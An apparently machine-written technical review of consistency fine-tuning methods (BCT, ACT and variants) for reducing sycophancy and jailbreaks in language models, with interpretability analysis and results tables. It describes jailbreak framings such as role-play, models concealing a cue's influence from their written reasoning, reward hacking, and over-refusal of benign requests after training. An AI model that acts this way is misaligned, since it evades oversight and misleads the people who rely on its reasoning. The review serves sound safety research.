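# What consistency fine-tuning changes inside language models' representations

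## Consistency fine-tuning and three ways it could work

Consistency fine-tuning is further training that makes a language model behave, or compute, similarly on prompts that differ only in something that should not matter. For example, a capable model answers A when asked "Which gas makes up most of the air? (A) nitrogen (B) oxygen". A consistent model still answers A if the user adds "I think it's B", but language models often shift towards B. This tendency to give the answer the user appears to want, instead of the one the model would otherwise give, is called sycophancy.

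A model can be consistent and still be wrong. If it wrongly answers "oxygen" to both the plain question and the other version, consistency training will preserve the mistake. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats good behaviour on the plain prompt as an assumption of the approach. Because models usually sample their answers at random from a distribution, the comparison is between probabilities. In an example from *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a model picks the suggested option 40% of the time with the suggestion and 5% of the time without it. Consistency means closing that gap, and the remaining 5% is ordinary error.

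The clean prompt is the plain request, and the cued prompt is the same request with distracting material added. Cues can be much less obvious than a stated opinion. Imran and colleagues' cues include an irrelevant "fun fact" about a wrong option, a wrong answer planted in the model's own previous turn, and a small black square that marks the right option in several worked examples and then a wrong option in the test question. In a jailbreak, the cue is a framing, such as a role-play, around a request that the model would refuse if asked directly.

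This report uses "cued prompt" for what Irpan and colleagues call a "wrapped prompt", because "wrapper" also appears in a hypothesis about trained models. Unlike a cue, which is text that someone typed, a shallow wrapper is a small learned change in the model's weights. It alters which behaviour appears but leaves the underlying computation largely intact.

Two training methods recur throughout this research. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) fine-tunes the model on the cued prompt, with its own response to the clean prompt as the target. Activation consistency training (ACT) instead moves the model's internal activations on the cued prompt towards the original model's activations on the clean one. Irpan and colleagues describe the difference as teaching a model what to say versus what to think. That distinction describes the training targets, which don't determine what the model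 learns in order to meet them. Training on outputs alone could still change how the model represents the prompt.

### Inside the model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token becomes a vector (a long list of numbers), and the vectors pass through a stack of layers, often dozens. The model's activations are the numbers it computes along the way, and its weights are numbers set during training that stay fixed while the model runs.

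Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself, where what one layer writes persists unless another layer deletes it. Within each layer, attention moves information from earlier positions to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, an output matrix turns the vector at the final position into logits, one score for each possible next token.

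The opinion in "I think it's B" has to go through three steps to change the answer. It enters the model at its own tokens. Attention carries some information about it to the last position of the prompt, where the model computes its next token. Later layers then use that information to raise the logit for "B". Training could interrupt this process at different steps and produce the same output.

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model on a smaller set of examples, adjusting the weights to reduce a loss, which is a measure of distance from the target. Full fine-tuning updates all the weights. Many researchers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced as a cheaper substitute: freeze each original weight matrix W₀ and learn a small correction beside it, so that an input x produces

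W₀x + BAx

where B and A are thin matrices whose shared inner dimension, the rank, is small. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, a rank-8 adapter has about 65,000 trainable numbers against nearly 17 million in the original. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model, and switching the adapter off afterwards brings that model back. This is convenient for anyone who wants to compare before and after.

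A small adapter can still change more than a model's surface behaviour. Low rank limits how each matrix can change, but the corrections in one layer alter the inputs of every layer above. The placement of the adapters also matters. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices. According to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, many later papers did the same, though the recent trend is to adapt all layers. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) train only attention and keep the MLP weights frozen. The stated aim of one of their methods is for attention to route information differently, so that the frozen MLPs receive inputs that lead to consistent activations.

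### Reading and editing activations

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. A researcher might collect activations from thousands of prompts, label each with the option that the user suggested, and train a classifier to predict the label. If the classifier does well on new prompts, the activations contain that information in a readable form, but the model may not use it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists as an open problem that probes detect correlations in activations rather than causal variables.

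Steering means adding a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs, to see how its behaviour changes. If adding a supposed "agree with the user" vector makes the model switch its answer from A to B, then later computation in the model responds to that vector. But ordinary prompts might never produce it.

In activation patching, researchers save a model's activations on a source prompt, run the model on a second prompt while overwriting selected activations with the saved ones, and see how the output changes (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). Patching clean activations into a cued run tests whether they are enough to restore the clean answer. Patching cued activations into a clean run tests whether the clean ones were necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other, since a model may have two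 components that can each produce the answer alone. Patching also only tracks what differs between the two prompts.

### The three readings

Suppose that training has worked, and the model that used to answer B on the cued prompt now answers A.

If fine-tuning works by **changed encoding**, the cue no longer alters the internal state from which the model computes the answer. The opinion's tokens are still in the prompt, but their effect is gone by the relevant layer and position.

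Under **changed readout**, the cue still has its internal effect, but later computation changes so that this effect no longer determines the answer. Similarly, a person can remember that a colleague guessed B and still answer A.

In **suppressed mention**, the cue still sways the answer, but the model stops mentioning it. Before training, its written reasoning might have included "since you think it's B". Afterwards, the reasoning supports oxygen as though the cue had played no part. Imran and colleagues call this obfuscation and attribute the pressure towards it to the training targets. A response to the clean prompt never refers to the cue, so BCT penalises any reference to it. They argue that matching activations constrains such references too.

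Suppressed mention can't by itself explain a fall in wrong answers, because the model would still be answering wrongly. It can explain why transcripts don't mention the cue. It can also apply when training partly succeeds, so that the cue changes fewer answers than before and the model no longer acknowledges it in the answers it still changes.

Changed readout and suppressed mention both count as suppressed expression, because an internal effect survives while an outward sign of it disappears. Under changed readout, the answer no longer reflects the cue, which is the goal of the training. This outcome isn't bad in itself, since a model that keeps track of the user's opinion can also reply to it, but some other prompt might make the surviving effect influence the answer again. Under suppressed mention, the cue still affects the answer but no longer appears in the explanation, which leaves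 anyone who monitors the model by reading its reasoning worse off than before.

The three readings predict different results. The probe in the table below tests whether the suggested option can be recovered from the activations at the last position of the cued prompt, at a middle layer. Both patches take the trained model's activations from that same position and layer and insert them into a run on the clean prompt. One patch does this in the trained model and the other in the original model.

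| Reading | Probe for the suggested option | Patch into the trained model's clean run | Patch into the original model's clean run | Written reasoning on the cued prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed encoding | Near chance | Answer stays A | Answer stays A | Reads as it would on the clean prompt |
| Changed readout | Succeeds | Answer stays A | Answer moves to B | May mention the opinion and set it aside, or leave it out |
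| Suppressed mention | Succeeds | Answer moves to B | Answer moves to B | Argues for B without mentioning the opinion |

Patching into the original model is the main way to separate encoding from readout, because the original's later layers still turn a trace of the cue into a B. The patch needs two checks. First, inserting the original model's own cued activations into its clean run at the same layer must change the answer from A to B. Otherwise the trace may not have reached the last position yet, and a null result can't be interpreted. Second, inserting the trained model's clean activations the same way should leave the answer at A. If it doesn't, the two models' activations have drifted too far apart for the patch to be informative.

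A probe is weaker evidence than a patch. Under any of the readings, it will detect the user's opinion at the tokens that state it, because "B" is one of them. Even at the last position, the residual stream can carry information that no later layer uses, so a probe may find the opinion there although the answer doesn't depend on it. If the probe succeeds but the patch into the original model leaves the answer at A, the patch is better evidence of what determines the answer.

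Written reasoning that doesn't mention the cue is consistent with all three readings. Leaving out an opinion that made no difference to the answer is not concealment, so Imran and colleagues count mentions only on questions where adding the cue switched the answer towards the suggested option.

### Why something inside always changes

It's tempting to put the sceptical view of consistency fine-tuning as "nothing changed inside, only the output did". In the usual set-ups this can't be literally true. Let h be the final residual-stream vector at the position where the model picks its answer, and W the output matrix. Leaving aside a fixed rescaling step, the logits are Wh. Run the original and the trained model on the same prompt, and if training left W alone, the logits differ by

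W(h_trained − h_original)

If this difference isn't zero, the two vectors can't be equal. The argument is clearest at the first token where the two responses differ, because both models have processed identical text up to that point.

The premise holds in the main studies, which all left the output matrix frozen. Irpan and colleagues fine-tuned only parameters within the attention blocks, Gautam and colleagues put their adapters on the attention matrices, and Imran and colleagues put theirs on the attention and MLP blocks. If they had also trained the output matrix, the answer could in principle have changed without any change in the activations before it.

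So arithmetic guarantees that a late activation changed. Experiments are informative if they show which layers changed, at which token positions, and in what content.

Whether training appears to have changed the encoding or the readout depends on which layer one examines. The token embeddings are frozen in these set-ups too, so the original and trained models start from identical vectors and diverge at some later layer. If they diverge at layer 20, a researcher who looks at layer 10 finds the cue's effect intact and concludes that the readout changed, while one who looks at layer 25 finds a state that already favours A and concludes that the encoding changed. They can both be right, because either claim is meaningful only for a stated layer.

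Token position matters because attention only carries information forward. When the opinion follows the question, as in the example, adding it doesn't change the activations at the question's tokens in either the original or the trained model. Only the opinion's tokens and those after them can carry its effect. If the opinion comes first, every token of the question can carry its effect too.

Content is the hardest to pin down, partly because there are two subtractions to keep apart. One compares two models on the same prompt. Gautam and colleagues average this difference over many prompts and treat the result as the direction in which training moved the model. The other compares two prompts in the same model, and this is the cue's effect. The readings are about whether the cue's effect shrank, and the two subtractions are related by a simple identity:

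(cue's effect after training) − (cue's effect before) = (training's shift on the cued prompt) − (training's shift on the clean prompt)

If training shifts the activations by the same amount on both prompts, the right-hand side is zero and the cue's effect is unchanged, however large the shift. Such a shift may reflect a new tone or answer format. But a small shift that occurs only when a cue is present could completely remove the cue's effect on the answer.

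A single model could combine changed encoding, changed readout and suppressed mention. Training might halve the signal from a user's "I think it's B" that reaches the last position, and later layers might discount most of what remains. The model would then answer A on easy questions, but on a hard question where A and B were nearly tied to begin with, the remaining signal could still tip the answer to B, with reasoning that never mentions the user. The mixture could also differ for kinds of cue that were not in the training data.

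## What the training objectives demand and how much outputs improve

Fine-tuning may change the encoding, the readout or only the wording, depending first on what the training loss penalises. BCT's loss depends only on the response and ACT's only on activations within the prompt, so each permits internal changes that the other would penalise.

### Training on the model's own clean response

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced BCT to fix a problem with chain-of-thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before its answer. When a user suggests a wrong option, models often write an argument for that option and never mention the suggestion. BCT has four steps, which Irpan, Turner and colleagues illustrate with a sum:

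1. Take a clean prompt, such as "What is 2+2?"
2. Sample the model's own response, "4".
3. Add a cue: "A math expert usually answers 5. What is 2+2?"
4. Fine-tune the model to respond "4" to the cued prompt.

For a response y with tokens y₁ to y_K, the loss is

L_BCT(θ) = −Σₖ log π_θ(yₖ | cued prompt, y₁ … yₖ₋₁), where y is a sample from π_θ₀(· | clean prompt)

Here θ denotes the weights being trained, θ₀ denotes the original weights, and π_θ gives the model's probability for each next token. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, except that the targets y are sampled from the original model's responses to the clean prompt. The average loss is therefore lowest when the trained model gives each response the same probability after the cued prompt as the original model gave it after the clean one.

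Because the targets are the model's own responses, nobody has to label correct answers, and the targets match the model's current ability. When Irpan and colleagues instead trained Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, on responses from the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, fell from 90.3% to 66.4%. With its own responses as targets, accuracy was 89.1%.

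Self-generated targets can also reinforce a fault the model already has. Africa and Mani, in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), found that the consistency methods they tested reduced reward hacking (passing a task's tests without doing the task) but amplified sycophancy. They attribute the difference to reward hacks being narrow and brittle, whereas agreeing with the user is a coherent strategy that survives changes to the prompt.

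Chua and colleagues built 10,000 training pairs from GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses, half of them with chain-of-thought. They phrased the user's suggestion in 64 ways and placed it at different points in the prompt. They chose the suggested option at random, so the user was sometimes right. If users in the training data were always wrong, a model could learn to avoid whatever they suggest instead of becoming consistent. The researchers also added 10,000 ordinary instructions, with the model's own responses, to preserve its ability to follow instructions.

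The original BCT study fine-tuned models through OpenAI's service, which doesn't expose activations, so it measured only behaviour. Later researchers applied BCT to models whose weights they could inspect.

The BCT loss includes no term for internal activations, so any computation that produces the target tokens satisfies it, whether the cue is gone from the residual stream or later layers discount it. The loss also doesn't constrain the trained model's behaviour on the clean prompt, which is used only to generate y.

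### Training on the model's own clean activations

ACT grew out of a patching experiment. Irpan and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight Google model, questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and replaced its activations with those from the same question without the suggestion. The model avoided the suggested answer 49% of the time without patching, 65% when they patched only layer 20, and 86% when they patched every layer and prompt position. ACT trains the model's weights to produce activations close to the patched ones without intervention.

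The original model first processes the clean prompt, and the researchers record its residual stream after each layer. The model in training then processes the cued prompt, and the loss is the average squared distance between the two sets of vectors:

L_ACT(θ) = mean over t and l of ‖h_θ(t, l; cued) − sg[h_θ₀(t, l; clean)]‖²

In this formula, h(t, l) is the residual-stream vector at token position t after layer l. The stop-gradient, sg, makes the training algorithm treat the clean activations as constants. If they could change, training might reduce the difference between the clean and cued activations by making the clean ones resemble the cued ones, or by collapsing both into the same uninformative vector. Computing the clean activations with the frozen original weights θ₀ prevents this.

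The positions t cover only the shared suffix, the run of identical tokens at the end of both prompts. In an example from Irpan and colleagues, the user says "I like answer A" and then asks for the sum of 2 and 2, with 5 as option A and 4 as option B. The opinion comes first, so the shared suffix includes the whole question. If the opinion came last, the suffix would contain only the fixed tokens that the chat template adds after a user's message. According to Imran and colleagues, the suffix in practice consists of these template tokens. Irpan and colleagues first tried matching activations at all positions, but training became unstable.

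ACT doesn't constrain activations at the cue's tokens, because the clean prompt has no corresponding tokens. A trained model can therefore represent "I like answer A" at those tokens as strongly as before. To lower the loss, it has to stop attention from carrying the opinion's effect into the suffix or cancel the effect there.

The ACT loss does not directly constrain the response either. If the loss fell to exactly zero, the activation at the last prompt position would match the original model's activation on the clean prompt. With a frozen output matrix, the probabilities for the first response token would also match. These probabilities determine the answer if it is a single letter. In a longer response, however, every later token can attend to the cue, whose representation the loss does not constrain.

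A perfect ACT loss would show only that the trained model's activations on cued prompts equal the *original* model's activations on clean prompts. The trained model's own clean activations might have moved, so the cue could still have an effect. Behaviour on clean prompts does change after ACT. In experiments by Irpan and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B's MMLU accuracy rose from 81.4% to 83.3%, although ACT had never trained it on a response. Measuring the cue's remaining effect therefore requires running the trained model on both cued and clean prompts.

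### Matching MLP states or attention patterns

Gautam and colleagues added two variants that apply the same idea to other parts of the transformer. The same network can supply the clean reference when its low-rank adapters are switched off.

MLP consistency training (MLPCT) matches the hidden vector inside each multilayer perceptron. An MLP expands its input x into a longer vector, then compresses the result and adds it to the residual stream. In these models the longer vector is

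m = SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x

where SiLU is a smooth function that shrinks negative numbers towards zero and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The loss is

L_MLPCT = mean over t and l of [1 − cos(m_cued, m_clean)]

The cosine depends only on the angle between two vectors, so the loss would be zero if the cue doubled the length of m without changing its direction.

Attention consistency training (AttCT) matches where the model attends. At each position, an attention head assigns weights that sum to one across the current and earlier positions. AttCT treats these weights, A, as a probability distribution:

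L_AttCT = mean over t, l and heads of JSD(A_clean ‖ A_cued)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is a bounded measure of how much two distributions differ, and it is zero when they are identical. Attention weights determine which positions a head reads from but not what information it copies, so a head can have the same attention weights on both prompts and still pass on different content.

In a post about the work, Gautam, Shah and colleagues say that ACT, MLPCT and AttCT operate over the longest shared token suffix. Besides what the table lists, all three leave the cue's tokens and the response unconstrained.

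| Method | What the loss penalises | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| BCT | Low probability of the clean response on the cued prompt | All activations |
| ACT | Squared distance between residual-stream vectors | Activations outside the shared suffix |
| MLPCT | Angle between MLP hidden vectors | Length of those vectors |
| AttCT | Difference between attention distributions | Information that the heads copy |

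### The same answer from different activations

A model with only two numbers in its activation shows how BCT can succeed without any change in encoding. The two numbers are the activation at the last prompt position of a middle layer, and the later layers reduce them to a weighted sum. This sum is the logit for A minus the logit for B, so when it is positive, the model gives A a higher probability than B.

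On the clean prompt the activation is (1, 0), and on the cued prompt it is (0.2, 0.9). With readout weights (1, −1), the scores are 1 and 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7. The model gives A a probability of 73% on the clean prompt but only 33% on the cued one. Training could repair this in several ways:

| Change | Clean score | Cued score | Squared distance between activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | −0.7 | 1.45 |
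| Readout weights become (1, 0) | 1 | 0.2 | 1.45 |
| Readout weights become (1, 8/9) | 1 | 1 | 1.45 |
| Cued activation becomes (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Setting the readout weights to (1, 0) makes the model favour A on both prompts. The activations haven't moved, so the squared distance between them is still 0.8² + 0.9² = 1.45. BCT would keep updating the model, because A's probability on the cued prompt is only 55%. The weights (1, 8/9) make A equally probable on both prompts and minimise the BCT loss, again without moving the activations. This solution changes only the readout. Moving the cued activation to (1, 0) changes the encoding instead, and the BCT loss is the same for both solutions.

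"Readout weights" here means everything after the chosen layer. The final output matrix was frozen in the experiments, so any change in the readout would have to come from the trained attention parameters in later layers.

ACT rules out the readout solutions, since they leave its loss at 1.45. But partly reducing the loss doesn't guarantee the right answer. Suppose training halves it to 0.72. The cued activation could then be (0.4, 0.6), which gives a score of −0.2 under the original readout, so the model still favours B. It could also be (1.6, 0.6), which is equally far from the clean activation but gives a score of 1. ACT weighs all directions in activation space equally, while the answer may depend on only a few. Gautam and colleagues give a similar explanation for ACT's failure to reduce the frustration a model expresses when users keep rejecting its answers.

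A low ACT loss is therefore direct evidence about activations on the training prompts but only indirect evidence about answers, and the reverse is true for BCT. Irpan and colleagues tracked activation distances during BCT and found that the distances didn't shrink.

### Similar gains on sycophancy

Irpan and colleagues compared BCT and ACT on five Google models: two sizes each of Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, and Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning mode off. They took training questions from the public question sets ARC, OpenBookQA and BIG-Bench Hard. They tested the models on the same MMLU questions with and without a user suggesting a wrong option. For each method, they tried several learning rates and kept the run that best balanced resisting suggestions with correctly answering questions without them.

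| Model | Avoids wrong suggestion: untrained | After ACT | After BCT | Clean accuracy: untrained | After ACT | After BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 64.0% | 61.7% | 61.0% | 58.6% | 61.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 82.4% | 80.0% | 76.9% | 77.7% | 78.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 73.3% | 74.0% | 65.9% | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 80.1% | 79.5% | 81.4% | 83.3% | 82.3% |
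| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 86.7% | 89.2% | 90.3% | 87.8% | 89.1% |

ACT improved the Gemma models' resistance to sycophancy by 11 to 15 percentage points, and BCT improved it by 10 to 13. Irpan and colleagues conclude that the two methods do equally well on sycophancy, which fits the Gemma results better than the Gemini results. On Gemini, which was already fairly resistant, BCT gained about 3 points. ACT gained 0.7 points, which was within the margin of error, and lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points.

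A model that ignored the user's suggestion would still sometimes pick the suggested option by mistake, so these percentages include some choices the cue didn't cause. Untrained Gemma 3 4B gets 34% of clean questions wrong. If those errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options, it would choose any particular one about 11% of the time. With the suggestion, it chose that option 38% of the time, so the cue added about 27 points. The same calculation gives about 15 points after BCT and 16 after ACT. On this rough estimate, more than half of the cue's effect remained after either method.

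The test can also give a high score to a model that has only learned to avoid whatever the user suggests. In the training pairs that Irpan and colleagues describe, the user prefers an incorrect option, and their test suggests only incorrect options, so such a model would do well on both. Testing with correct suggestions would expose the problem, because the model would then reject right answers.

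### Larger gains on jailbreaks, with more refusals

For jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues took harmful instructions from the HarmBench dataset and added framings, such as a role-play or a long list of harmless requests that hides the harmful one. They kept only the cases where the model refused the clean instruction but complied with the framed version, which left 830 to 1,330 training examples per model.

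They then measured how often jailbreaks succeeded on two other benchmarks, ClearHarm and WildguardTest. A model that refuses everything would score perfectly on these, so they also measured how often models answered harmless requests that look dangerous. The table shows averages for Gemini 2.5 Flash over two benchmarks of each type.

| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Successful jailbreaks | Benign requests answered |
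|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 57.5% | 93.8% |
| After ACT | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| After BCT | 5.7% | 75.5% |

BCT nearly eliminated successful jailbreaks, but the model also refused about a quarter of the benign requests, up from about 6%. This is unsurprising because every BCT target in the training data is a refusal, so a model could lower its loss by refusing more readily whenever a prompt has an elaborate framing. Such a model would resist jailbreaks even if the framing still changed its representation of the request as much as before.

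It is unclear how much of the improvement came about this way. Irpan and colleagues report that other BCT runs had smaller safety gains and refused fewer benign requests. They expect adding examples of benign requests to the training data would help, but left them out to compare the methods in isolation. The benign tests also included only 191 requests in total.

ACT's results depended heavily on the model. It cut the attack success rate on ClearHarm from 71.3% to 13.5% for Gemma 2 27B, but only from 76.4% to 56.3% for Gemma 3 27B. BCT cut the rates to 3.5% and 11.0%, respectively.

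The gap between the methods may come partly from what ACT does not constrain. When a jailbreak adds text at the end of the prompt, few tokens remain in the shared suffix. A harmful answer is also much longer than a single-letter answer, so later tokens have many chances to attend to the framing.

The responses that Irpan and colleagues print are consistent with this. One jailbreak asks Gemini to play a cocky internet expert who never declines a question, then requests instructions for a step in making an illegal drug. After BCT, the model drops the role and refuses. After ACT, it stays in character and addresses its audience as "folks", but gives warnings instead of instructions, so the framing still affects the response. Irpan and colleagues report that ACT-trained models avoided requests in this way more often in general.

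When Gemini was trained with both losses, 6.6% of jailbreaks succeeded and the model answered 75.7% of benign requests, almost the same as with BCT alone. Irpan and colleagues suspect that BCT's gradients far outweighed ACT's, because the team had given the ACT loss a very small weight.

### Why BCT's results differ between studies

Gautam and colleagues found a much larger gap between the methods on sycophancy, in the opposite direction from the jailbreak results. They trained five open-weight models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and used a measure from Chua and colleagues called the biased reasoning rate:

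BRR = P(suggested wrong option | cued prompt) − P(same option | clean prompt)

The fraction of the cue's effect that remains is the rate after training divided by the rate before. On held-out prompts, this fraction was 0.78 after BCT, 0.19 after MLPCT, 0.04 after ACT and 0.019 after AttCT.

In the original study, by Chua and colleagues, BCT cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's biased reasoning rate from 23% to 3%, or 0.14 of the original rate, when the user suggested an answer. These results came from question sets that weren't part of the training. A control model trained on prompts without cues, paired with its own responses to them, fell to 16%, or 0.72 of the original rate. BCT in the study by Gautam and colleagues thus had about as much effect as the control training had on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

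The choice of models can't fully explain this, because Irpan and colleagues also used two of them. The next table compares the fraction of the effect that remained on MMLU. The figures for Irpan and colleagues use the rough correction for ordinary errors described above.

| Model and study | After BCT | After ACT |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, Irpan and colleagues | about 0.6 | about 0.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B, Gautam and colleagues | 1.01 | 0.00 |
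| Gemma 3 27B, Irpan and colleagues | about 0.6 | about 0.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B, Gautam and colleagues | 0.92 | −0.02 |

The studies disagree about ACT as well as BCT. The cue's strength differed even before training, when it added about 27 points for Gemma 3 4B in one study and 52 in the other. The training also differed. Irpan and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each method and updated the attention parameters directly, while Gautam and colleagues made one pass over 4,000 prompts with rank-8 adapters.

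Undertraining seems the most likely reason for BCT's weak result in the newer study. Gautam and colleagues trained Gemma 3 27B with BCT on sycophancy prompts, and 0.66 of the sycophancy effect remained. Only 0.42 remained when they trained the same model with BCT on jailbreak prompts alone. If training on a different problem reduces sycophancy more, the sycophancy run can't have reached the limit of what BCT can do.

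The learning rate may also have been too low. Gautam and colleagues report a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ for their tests of MLPCT and AttCT settings. The peak rate was nearly 70 times higher, at 2 × 10⁻⁴, in an experiment where BCT completely stopped a model from adopting personas planted in the prompt. If BCT on sycophancy used the lower rate, a single pass may have been too little training.

One of their MLPCT tests shows how sensitive these short runs are. Gautam and colleagues replaced the cosine distance with a mean squared error between vectors scaled to unit length. For unit vectors u and v,

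‖u − v‖² = 2(1 − cos(u, v))

so the two losses have the same minimum and differ only by a constant factor. Yet 0.13 of the cue's effect remained with the cosine and 0.67 with the squared error. The paper attributes this to lost information about the size of the activations, but the cosine discards overall length too. The size of the loss, which can affect how far a short run gets, is a more plausible cause. A difference of this kind between BCT and ACT could have the same origin.

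The form of the targets could also matter. BCT spreads its loss over all tokens in the response, and in a long chain of reasoning only some of those tokens depend on the cue. ACT applies its loss at the position where the response begins. ACT may therefore change a multiple-choice answer with less training, even if BCT would catch up later.

The jailbreak results also point to differences in training. On ClearHarm, BCT cut Gemma 3 27B's jailbreak rate from 76.4% to 11.0% in the study by Irpan and colleagues, but Gautam and colleagues saw no improvement (49% before training, 51% after). Only 164 clean prompts for that model passed their filter, and as few as 65 for another. AttCT did better, lowering the average ClearHarm rate across five models from 35% to 27%, but it raised the rate for Qwen3-4B, which had refused almost everything, from 6% to 27%.

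These studies don't establish that either BCT or ACT is inherently better at removing sycophancy. A fair comparison would tune both methods on the same data and train with each until test performance stopped improving.

In Gautam and colleagues' experiments, ACT almost eliminated the effect of a suggested answer. The effect settled near zero instead of becoming negative, so the models hadn't simply learned to avoid what the user suggested. But the same training did far less on Anthropic's sycophancy benchmark, where users state a view and then ask the model to choose a lettered option such as "Agree" or "Disagree". The average rate of siding with the user fell only from 0.90 to 0.80, on a scale where 0.5 means no sycophancy.

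BCT's average was also about 0.8, but most of its improvement came from Gemma 3 27B, which dropped from 0.92 to 0.46. The other four models averaged 0.90 before BCT and 0.88 after.

A model might take "Do you agree?" as a request to infer what the user thinks, so these questions may partly measure something other than willingness to abandon a correct answer. Chua and colleagues left the benchmark out of their study because GPT-3.5 Turbo, when it reasoned aloud, would openly say that it was choosing the user's view. Even so, a model can be almost unaffected by "I think it's B" and still take the user's side on most questions of opinion.

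## Controlled experiments on whether fine-tuning adds a shallow wrapper

If adjusting a few neurons can turn one behaviour into another, large gains in output scores are weak evidence of how a model's representations changed. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) argue that fine-tuning usually works this way, with the model keeping its old abilities and learning a small correction on top of them, which they call a wrapper.

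It is hard to check whether fine-tuning adds a shallow wrapper to a large language model, because nobody knows exactly which abilities the model had before. In a small synthetic task, researchers write the training data and sometimes the weights, so they know what the model could do beforehand and which shortcuts the new data offer. They can also train a second model that never had the ability being studied.

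### Counting letters and writing plot twists

Jain and colleagues say that a model has a capability f if a linear readout of some layer gives f(x) for every input x in the relevant domain. A fine-tuned model has a wrapper g if it computes g(f(x)) and g occupies a small part of the network.

In their main experiment, a transformer with about 3 million parameters learned to count how often a given letter appeared in part of a string. In one version, 99.9% of the counting questions in pretraining were about a and 0.1% were about b. The researchers then fine-tuned the model to count b, using strings with exactly one more b than a. A model can solve these either by learning to count b or by counting a as before and adding one. In the second case, f(x) is the number of a's and g(n) = n + 1.

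The model relied on the shortcut, doing well on strings with the pattern and poorly on strings without it. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored its ability to count a, while its accuracy on b fell. A linear probe could still read the number of a's from the residual stream. When the researchers trained the model to count a again, it recovered in about 3,000 steps. A control model that had first learned to count b needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate to learn to count a.

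The pruning result is the most direct evidence that the wrapper is small, but the search uses old-task data to pick the neurons whose deletion should most reduce the loss on that task. The result therefore shows that a tiny edit can restore the ability, but not that fine-tuning changed only those neurons.

The result also depends on the training conditions. At a higher learning rate, the probe became less accurate. In similar tests on transformers with weights compiled from a hand-written counting program, the highest learning rate damaged the old ability so badly that it didn't return. When pretraining had included plenty of questions about b, the model relied less on the shortcut, and its ability to count a returned within 100 to 1,000 steps. The wrapper claim is therefore best supported for fine-tuning at lower learning rates, when an old ability already partly solves the new task.

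One variant resembles a jailbreak. The model learned several instruction tokens that all meant "count", but fine-tuning used only one of them. After fine-tuning, the model no longer counted *a* correctly when given that token. It still counted *a* perfectly when given the others, as long as pretraining had included enough questions about *b*.

Jain and colleagues repeated the revival test on a more realistic model, with 91 million parameters, that writes children's stories according to instructions. They fine-tuned it to stop writing plot twists, then trained it on stories with twists. The control was a model pretrained on stories without twists. Only one fine-tuning method reduced twists to the control's starting rate. That method removed stories with twists from the data and added the instruction "Twist" to stories that had no twist.

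| Share of stories with a twist | Before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned against twists, higher learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Fine-tuned against twists, lower learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Never saw twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The fine-tuned models recovered faster, but these numbers are noisy. Nearly all of them are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each was measured on about 16 stories. If so, 56% is nine stories and 31% is five. The loss on stories with twists is better evidence, because in the fine-tuned models it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level the control never reached.

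### Entity tracking

Fine-tuning can also strengthen an existing ability. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied how Llama-7B, a language model from Meta, keeps track of objects. The model reads that the apple is in box F, the computer is in box Q and so on for seven boxes, then has to complete "Box F contains the". They compared Llama-7B with Vicuna, a version fine-tuned on user conversations, and with Goat and FLoat, two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic. The arithmetic training also made Goat and FLoat better at the box task.

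A circuit of 72 attention heads in the original model could do the task alone. The same heads were tested in each fine-tuned model by replacing every other head's output with its average.

| Model | Accuracy of the full model | Accuracy with only the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | 82% | 72% |

Random sets of heads scored about zero, so all four models rely on the original circuit. But the circuit explains a smaller share of the improvement than of total performance. Goat gained 16 percentage points over Llama, and the original heads account for only 7 of them. When Prakash and colleagues searched for circuits in Goat and FLoat from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that roughly contained the original 72.

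The extra heads did the same jobs as the old ones. Some passed on the position of the right object, and others used that position to fetch the object itself. Copying the outputs of the fetching heads from a fine-tuned model into Llama raised Llama's accuracy to the fine-tuned model's level.

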